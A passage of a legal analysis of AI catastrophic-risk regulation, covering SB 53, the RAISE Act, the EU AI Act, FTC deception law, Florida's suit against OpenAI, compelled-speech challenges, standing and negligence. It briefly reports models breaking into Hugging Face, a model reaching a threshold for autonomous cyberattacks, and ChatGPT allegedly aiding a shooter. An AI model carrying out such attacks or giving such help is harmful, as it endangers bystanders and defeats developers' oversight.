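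The larger problem is that a company might never cross the threshold. Training methods improve, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. Nesov considers a case in which one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient. A competitor could then match that model with about 10²⁶ operations, and with slightly better methods it could stay outside the law. His figures are guesses, but any fixed threshold will eventually have this problem.

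California's legislators expected to revise the definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, though only the legislature can adopt them. One criterion, repeated on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, is whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. They mostly can't at present because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

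Kaplan discusses using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, to set voluntary limits on the pace of AI development. Unlike a count of operations, this measure would reflect better training methods. But it leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, which SB 53 includes in its count. A legal threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more direct than either measure, but a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied.

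### What developers published, and one alleged breach

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The fine for breaking a framework applies to the document the statute requires, so SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from revising the voluntary policy in February 2026 to drop a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Other companies may have done something similar. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had warned that many of them were quietly retreating from their commitments.

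The best-known accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards for such a model in case it acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act independently over long periods, and that it had no sign this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied with SB 53.

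Neither side disputed that the framework was binding, which is new. But they disagreed about what OpenAI had meant by its own words, and a developer that writes an ambiguous promise can usually point to a plausible reading under which it kept that promise. No enforcement action over the complaint seems to have followed by early December. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

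There is one sign of a framework affecting a developer's conduct. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Ignoring a threshold in its own framework could have put OpenAI in breach of SB 53. But the company had just publicly explained how its models broke into Hugging Face, so it had good reasons to be careful regardless of the statute.

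### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a stronger law than California's SB 53. The RAISE Act, as approved in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This duty would have applied regardless of what the developer had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version closely follows SB 53. It drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

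New York's act kept some advantages over California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, which could eventually make it harder for developers to get away with vague frameworks. But New York, California and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified under any of the three laws.

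The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to reduce risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. That total includes the operations used to generate artificial training data. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU's rules are therefore likely to cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 does not, if Anthropic offers them in Europe.

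Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider that finds its model helps people make weapons, and publishes this accurately, still breaks the law if it does nothing about the risk. In California, the same provider would break the law only if it had promised in its framework to act.

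The EU did not define in detail how much mitigation is enough. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies still write their own framework and decide what level of risk they will accept, much as they do in California, but in the EU the Commission can reject what they decide. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand documents, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not yet seem to have used these powers publicly against a frontier developer.

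### Deception law

A false safety claim can be illegal even where no AI statute applies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

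A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer advertises that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, it must already have tests that support the figure. As with a registration statement, the developer can avoid testing by leaving the claim out.

The FTC has applied this rule to AI products. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy, when testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of exaggerating their ability to detect weapons. In one school, the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

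The FTC's main tool against an AI developer would be an order that made later violations expensive. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and it has had more difficulty recovering money for consumers since a 2021 Supreme Court decision. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order and had to set up a new privacy program with an independent assessor.

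Deception law is poorly suited to catastrophic misuse because it protects customers. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help will want to know whether it gives correct answers, but might not switch after learning that it had also helped a stranger develop a pathogen. A developer could therefore argue that a false statement about its biological safeguards did not affect consumers' choices and so was not deceptive under section 5. SB 53 avoids this argument by directly prohibiting false statements about catastrophic risk.

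The other half of section 5, on unfair practices, can apply to a company that has promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham over weak computer security that had allowed hackers to steal customers' card details. The court held that the hackers' crimes did not excuse the company. By analogy, a developer might be liable for safeguards so poor that criminals could easily misuse its model.

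The FTC currently seems unlikely to make that argument. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews, arguing that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set aside its order against the company and refused to condemn a tool because someone might misuse it.

State attorneys general can act without the FTC, since every state has a similar law. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI product that summarized patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such numbers. A state could similarly challenge a developer's published figure for how often its safeguards block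 weapons requests.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is the broadest use of deception law against a developer so far. The state filed it on June 1 against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and public nuisance law, and disclaims any federal claim.

The statements Florida attacks fall into roughly three groups:

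- OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Florida says the free version did not check users' ages and that parental controls worked only if a family chose to link its accounts.
- OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a reliable help with health, business and much else, and Altman compared one model to a team of experts with doctorates. Florida says the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.
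- OpenAI described safety as "core to our mission". Florida says it put growth first.

The claim about teenagers looks the most promising for the state, because it is fairly specific, parents may well have relied on it, and a court can compare it with how the product worked. The statement about OpenAI's mission is probably puffery. The complaint about reliability falls between the two. Some of Florida's evidence concerns AI chatbots in general, including a study that found errors in about 45% of answers about the news. OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, although a notice inside the product does not necessarily cure a misleading advertisement.

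Much of the complaint is about misuse. Florida alleges that a student who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 had asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun minutes before the attack. It also alleges that the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel had used ChatGPT for information about explosives. These alleged uses are smaller-scale versions of the pathogen request, and the complaint shows that a state can at least bring such conduct before a court under a general consumer law.

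The two deaths at the university fit the deception theory less well. The gunman caused them, the victims had not relied on OpenAI's advertisements, and the gunman was not deceived about the product in any way that matters. Florida therefore also argues that ChatGPT is unfair to the public. It repeatedly alleges in its complaint that the harms are substantial, outweigh the benefits and cannot reasonably be avoided, wording that closely follows the federal test for unfair practices. Under this theory, the state would not need to prove a false statement, but it would have to persuade the court that the law protects bystanders as well as customers.

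Florida is seeking an order stopping the disputed practices in the state, measures to end the alleged nuisance, and a ruling that Altman is personally liable because he directed the product's design and safety policies. The state's act also allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The product has millions of users in Florida, so the total could be large, depending on how a court counts violations. The case seems to be at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided whether any of the statements was deceptive.

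### Does enforcement reward silence?

Under deception law alone, a developer that publishes a detailed safety policy and falls short of it is easier to sue than one that publishes nothing, so the companies most willing to explain themselves would face the most litigation. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a company to make fewer safety promises.

Privacy law had the same problem. Most American websites once had no general duty to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC could pursue those that published one and broke it. California responded with a law, in force since 2004, that requires commercial websites collecting personal information from its residents to post a policy and comply with it. SB 53 likewise requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it, so they can no longer avoid liability by publishing nothing.

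A developer's safety framework can still be vague. Website operators learned to write privacy policies that permitted nearly everything, and a developer can likewise promise to "consider" and "review" without committing itself to any result. SB 53's list of ten subjects helps a little, because readers can compare two frameworks and see which company has avoided an answer. Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework cannot find a breach of a promise the company never made. New York's new office might use its rule-writing power to require more precise commitments. The EU deals with vagueness more directly, since a provider there must reduce systemic risks regardless of what it wrote in its framework.

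## Constitutional limits on compelled testing and disclosure

A legislature could deal with vague safety frameworks by specifying what developers must write in them. But a law that requires a company to publish something compels speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is making that argument against a California law on training data. It is also suing Colorado, arguing that a duty to prevent discrimination violates both free speech and equal protection.

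### Three tests for compelled speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the tests that courts apply:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
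| *Zauderer* | For commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and usually survive *Zauderer*, so the choice of test often decides the case.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate information about a service.

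Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond misleading advertisements. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied it to a warning about radiation from cell phones, although nobody had accused the retailers of deception. Judges also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disputed the risk. Experts also disagree about how much a language model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a mandatory warning about that risk could fail for the same reason.

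### Where courts have drawn the line

*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) concerned the law on minerals from the Congo and its neighbors. Companies had to investigate their suppliers, report the results, and say in those reports if they had not found a product to be "DRC conflict free". The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement to use that phrase. It held that *Zauderer* covered advertising and product labels, not these reports, and that the phrase made companies condemn their own products as ethically tainted. Companies still had to investigate and report, since the manufacturers had challenged only the required wording on free-speech grounds. An SEC rule requiring a developer to report the result of a biology test would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring it to call its model "not proven safe".

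The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The state had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech. But it held that these reports would reveal the company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", so it applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law.

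In another case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. This law is closer to an AI safety duty because it required companies to assess a danger and say what they were doing about it. The court applied strict scrutiny here too, because companies would have had to "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content.

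The most recent ruling, on November 9, 2026, concerned two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably violates the First Amendment by requiring companies to report emissions from the rest of their supply chains and from their customers, and by requiring reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

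Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing before that ruling, suggested that judges are more receptive to laws that require a company to disclose facts about a product than to laws that require it to make judgments or criticize itself. The climate decision mostly fits that pattern. Supply-chain emissions are also numbers, but a company has to estimate them from what other businesses do. An AI developer can count how often testers got past its safeguards, much as a factory can measure its fuel use, but estimating the chance that a model will contribute to a pandemic is more like writing a climate-risk report.

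The Supreme Court may soon change these rules. In *PhRMA v. O'Day*, drug companies are challenging an Oregon law that requires them to report information to a state agency, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2025. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* lists the first issue as whether such reporting gets only intermediate scrutiny when it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views, as it does for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*). The request suggests interest but does not mean the Court has agreed to hear the case.

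### xAI against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether copyright protects any of it, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it and why. xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Simpson, 2026) and argues that the law also compels speech and is too vague.

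On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to influence its models' output, since nothing in the statute regulates that output.

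Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning under this stricter test, because the evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to. But an injunction requires a likelihood of success, so xAI lost at this stage. Bernal was also not persuaded that the statute is vague because it does not define "dataset", noting that xAI had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

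xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction and that it has no economic reason to publish these summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, replies that the Supreme Court has said commercial speech is only "usually" defined that way. It adds that tobacco sellers have no economic reason to publish health warnings either. The brief also points out that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets, and ingredient labels are a familiar kind of compelled disclosure. The second reply seems the strongest, because a disclosure law that applied only to companies eager to disclose would be pointless.

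The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, also supports California. It argues in its brief that courts should apply relaxed review to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). xAI asked the court on November 18 to reverse Bernal, and no decision had appeared by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

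The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it. A developer that filtered out virology papers might have to mention this under AB 2013's topic on data cleaning. But the law doesn't require the filtering, and a high-level summary may be too general to show whether it worked. The legal precedent matters more. If the Ninth Circuit finds that facts about training data are not commercial speech, California would have more difficulty defending SB 53, which requires more than facts from developers.

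### xAI against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over SB 24-205, the law requiring reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The company brought six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, the National Law Review reported.

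Colorado did not oppose a pause in enforcement. Weiser had already expressed reservations about SB 24-205, and the legislature was considering a replacement. On April 27, at the request of all sides, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law or opening an investigation under it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has not yet made that request and must do so within 28 days after the state finishes its rules.

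The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189, the disclosure law Colorado enacted in May. Suppose the state finishes its rules on January 15, 2027, and xAI files its motion by the deadline of February 12. If the court denies the injunction on June 1, Weiser's office could pursue only violations after June 15, even though the law takes effect on January 1. The order's wording protects every company, although Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe it as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI.

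As of mid-November, the docket showed no motion for an injunction and no amended complaint. Colorado removed the duty of care, the main target of both xAI and the Justice Department, when it replaced the law. If xAI continues, it will probably have to argue mostly about compelled disclosure, as it does in California. No court has ruled on any of its claims against Colorado.

### Does preventing disparate impact compel discrimination?

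The Justice Department made two equal-protection arguments. First, it argued that a duty to avoid disparate impact forces companies to discriminate, because a company that fears liability for outputs that differ by group will adjust its model until the gap disappears. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Second, it argued that Colorado's law authorized intentional discrimination by exempting systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

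The first argument is right that companies are tempted to equalize selection rates, which is cheaper than proving that a hiring model predicts job performance. The Supreme Court warned in 2015 that disparate-impact liability could lead to quotas if courts did not limit it. But Colorado's law covered only *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, and a company can often remove a disparity at the design stage, as *Ricci* allows, without treating anyone differently by race.

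The argument would also invalidate much more than Colorado's law. Title VII has put employers under the same pressure for decades, and the federal government must respect equal protection too. A court that accepted the argument in full would have to explain how the disparate-impact provision Congress passed in 1991 could survive. The department's position is also new, though that doesn't make it legally wrong. In the 2022 settlement, the department itself required Meta to meet numerical targets for the racial mix of people who saw housing ads.

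The objection to the exemption is stronger, especially since the Court's 2023 college admissions decision, because the exemption listed diversity as a reason to excuse different treatment. Colorado could have replied that it only declined to punish that treatment under one statute and left federal bans on discrimination in place. A court could also have struck down the exemption and kept the duty of care.

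### Does it compel speech?

xAI's free-speech argument is that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that Colorado would have forced it to change its training data and the standing instructions it gives its models, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), xAI accuses the state of trying to embed its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". It has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression.

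This argument is weak when applied to a model that ranks job applicants. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech because it may require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A ranking that determines who gets an interview is part of the hiring decision, even though the model expresses it in words or numbers. Colorado's duty applied only to systems used for important decisions like these.

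The argument is much stronger for a chatbot's answers about history or politics. A state that required those answers to treat groups evenly would be regulating what people read, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The developer of a general-purpose model may have to make one change that affects both its rankings and its conversational answers, so xAI's complaint is stronger than it would be from a company that sells only hiring software.

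### Reporting a danger or changing an answer

A duty to publish facts about safety tests is probably safer from challenge than a duty to change a model's answers on disputed subjects. But some reporting duties may be no safer than some duties to change a model.

SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework looks fairly secure against a First Amendment challenge, since the Ninth Circuit accepted in *X Corp.* that existing policies may be commercial speech, and developers choose their own wording. xAI published a framework on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable because developers must give their own judgment of a danger, as companies had to in the child-risk and climate-risk reports that the court blocked. California could answer that the danger of a pathogen is a less political subject than hate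 speech and that SB 53 does not require developers to reach any particular conclusion.

It is also unclear whether such a summary is commercial speech. Bernal classed AB 2013's summaries as probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but most of the people a pathogen would kill are not customers. Deception law fits catastrophic risk poorly for the same reason. If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, preventing mass death would easily count as a compelling interest, but a developer could argue that the law is not narrowly tailored because California could have required confidential reports to officials instead of public ones. SB 53 already requires confidential reports for incidents and for risks from internal use. If the Supreme Court takes *O'Day*, its decision may settle how much protection confidential reporting gives.

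A duty to make models refuse requests for weapons instructions restricts speech more directly, if a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if other courts hold that it is, a state could define the forbidden material narrowly, as step-by-step help with a biological weapon, and would have a strong reason for the ban. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The case only partly supports such a ban, because the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, and no AI developer would concede that. Still, a narrow refusal rule could be easier to defend than a requirement to publish an opinion about the probability of catastrophe.

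Requiring developers to run specified tests and keep the results, but not to comment on them, may be the option least open to a compelled-speech challenge. Running a test is conduct rather than speech, and the record would contain measurements. The duty to investigate suppliers survived in the minerals case, but this is weak support because the manufacturers had not challenged that duty as compelled speech.

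### Federal efforts to displace state law

State AI laws also face federal pressure. In the December 2025 executive order, the president criticized Colorado's law by name and directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. The order also required the Commerce Department to list onerous state AI laws by March 11, 2026. Cooper and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had published no list by April 29, and that the Justice Department did not mention the task force when it announced its Colorado intervention.

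The order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to challenge it in court. It could argue preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law, but SB 53 has little to conflict with because there is no federal statute on frontier AI. It could also argue that states are burdening interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

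Congress could displace state law far more easily, and several proposals would have done so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes another draft, which Senate negotiators were working on in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state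 AI laws.

By early December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, including a revised bill from Trahan. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

A bar like the one in the June draft would have suspended SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It probably would not have applied to general state laws on discrimination and deception, which do not target the development of models. It would not have affected Title VII or the securities laws, which are federal.

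## What it means for a risk to have no identifiable victim

However the disputes over free speech and federal preemption end, a law can do little about catastrophic misuse unless somebody is able to enforce it. People who doubt that existing law is enough often say that the risk has no identifiable victim. The phrase can describe five situations, and each causes trouble under a different legal doctrine:

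| Situation | Example | Doctrine it strains |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has not happened | A user has instructions for altering a virus but has made nothing | Standing, and the rule that a risk alone is not an injury a court will compensate |
| The victims will be identifiable only afterwards | A user plans to release the virus in a crowd but has not chosen where | The duty of care, which some courts limit to people the defendant could have identified |
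| The harm falls thinly on everyone | AI-written falsehoods make all news slightly less reliable | Standing, which requires an injury of one's own |
| A criminal stands between developer and victim | A gunman asks a chatbot how his weapon works | Causation |
| The harm exceeds what the developer could pay, or leaves nobody to sue | A pandemic costs ten times what the developer is worth | Damages, which an insolvent company cannot pay |

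The earlier example of a user who asks a general-purpose model how to make a pathogen more contagious may raise all of these problems at once. If the user released the pathogen, particular people would suffer serious harm. But a court would still have to decide whether the developer owed anything to people it could not have named, whether the crime broke the causal link between the model and the deaths, and where the money for damages would come from.

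### Suing before anything has happened

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), that requires an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it. In *Lujan*, environmental groups challenged a rule that exempted American-backed projects abroad from a check on their effects on endangered species. Two members said they had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where the animals lived, and meant to go back, but neither had definite plans. The Supreme Court held that "some day" intentions do not show an imminent injury. It also held that Congress could not remove the injury requirement by letting any citizen sue, because the interest everyone shares in seeing the government obey the law is not a personal injury. For the same reason,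 Congress probably could not give every American the right to sue a reckless AI developer in federal court.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) concerned lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept their calls with people overseas. The Court ruled five to four that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that these plaintiffs relied on a series of guesses about whom the government would target and how. Some had paid for flights to talk to their contacts in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. By the same reasoning, stockpiling masks for fear of an AI-designed virus would not create standing. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases, but an AI-designed virus would harm a plaintiff only if a user got past the model's safeguards, made the virus and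 released it, and the virus then reached the plaintiff.

Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), people can be identified by name and still lack standing to claim damages. TransUnion, a credit bureau, put alerts on the files of people whose names matched those on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer saw the alert on Sergio Ramirez's file and refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. During the period in question, TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. There was no proof that anyone outside the company had seen the false alerts on the other 6,332. The Court held, again five to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the alerts. TransUnion could have named all the others, but they had not yet been harmed. The Court added that a risk of future harm can sometimes support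 a request for an injunction, so an injunction is the more promising route for someone suing before an attack.

### A small risk to everyone

Some invented numbers show what happens when a risk is large in total but tiny for each person. Say that a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million of the 340 million people in the United States. The annual risk to one person is:

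0.0001 × 1,000,000 / 340,000,000 ≈ 1 in 3.4 million

That amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Courts have occasionally accepted such statistical victims as grounds for a lawsuit. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Estimates of a person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000. The court inferred that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get cancer because of the rule.

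On these figures, the model is more dangerous than the pesticide. Over 70 years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 49,000, with about ten expected deaths in a group of 500,000. But there is a 99.3% chance that the pandemic never happens in that time. The pesticide rule was very likely to hurt a few members of the group, while the model would probably hurt none of them but might kill over a thousand at once. A judge who wants to see at least one probable victim could therefore accept a claim based on the smaller danger and reject one based on the larger.

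The Supreme Court has since made even the pesticide argument harder. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), it required environmental groups to identify a member who would suffer harm, rather than rely on the likelihood that some of their many members would. These rules apply to federal courts, but state courts set their own, and a state attorney general enforcing a state statute does not need a personal injury.

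A plaintiff who has standing must still show actual harm to recover damages for negligence, and exposure to a risk usually does not count. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, spent about an hour of each working day for three years covered in asbestos dust at Grand Central Terminal in New York. His experts put his added risk of dying from a related disease at between 1% and 5%. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that under the federal law on injured railroad workers, he could not recover for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms. It also refused him a lump sum for medical checkups. California does allow people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring they reasonably need, but that would not help before a pathogen's release, when nobody has been exposed.

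Some legal theorists disagree with the rule. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing people to a risk makes them worse off even if nothing comes of it. But changing the rule would probably achieve little here, because no individual would have a claim worth bringing. If a life is worth $10 million, a 1 in 3.4 million risk of death is worth about $3. All Americans' claims together would be worth $1 billion a year. A class action could combine them, but after *TransUnion* every member of a federal class needs standing to recover damages.

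### Whose harm each law counts

The laws discussed so far differ in whom they protect and who can enforce them:

| Law | Whose harm counts | Who may sue | Is action possible before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law | People disadvantaged as members of a protected group | Those people, and public agencies | Seldom, since someone has usually applied the practice already |
| Securities law | Investors | Investors who lost money, and the SEC | The SEC can act on a misleading filing before anyone loses money |
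| Deception and unfair-practices law | Mainly consumers | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | Public enforcers can act if harm is likely |
| SB 53 | The public, but the state need not show harm | California's attorney general, plus employees who suffer retaliation | Yes, once a developer breaks a requirement |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | The public | The European Commission | Yes |
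| Negligence | Anyone the defendant foreseeably endangers and then injures | The injured person or the family | Not for damages |

Discrimination law can apply even when nobody can identify the individual victims. In the earlier hiring example, another 100 women would have advanced if selection rates had been equal, and nobody can say which 100. A court can still act because the employer has already applied the practice to a known group of women, whereas a disease that has not spread has no such group of victims.

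Securities law has no difficulty finding its victims, but a developer's investors are few compared with the people a pandemic could kill.

A public enforcer of a transparency statute doesn't need a victim. California could seek a fine from a developer that broke its own framework even if the user with the pathogen request never existed. Public enforcers can also use older laws this way, as Florida is doing in its consumer-protection suit against OpenAI. A federal judge returned that suit to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

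### The case for negligence law

Negligence is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for injuries. It protects everyone, and it applies even to a developer that has promised nothing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that negligence law already binds frontier developers, so no legislature has to extend it to AI. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and companies owe that duty to anyone their activities foreseeably endanger.

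One of their three illustrations resembles the pathogen request. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people could misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. The criminal could not have done this without the model, or if the safeguards had been better. They think the company would plausibly be liable.

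A well-known formula for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

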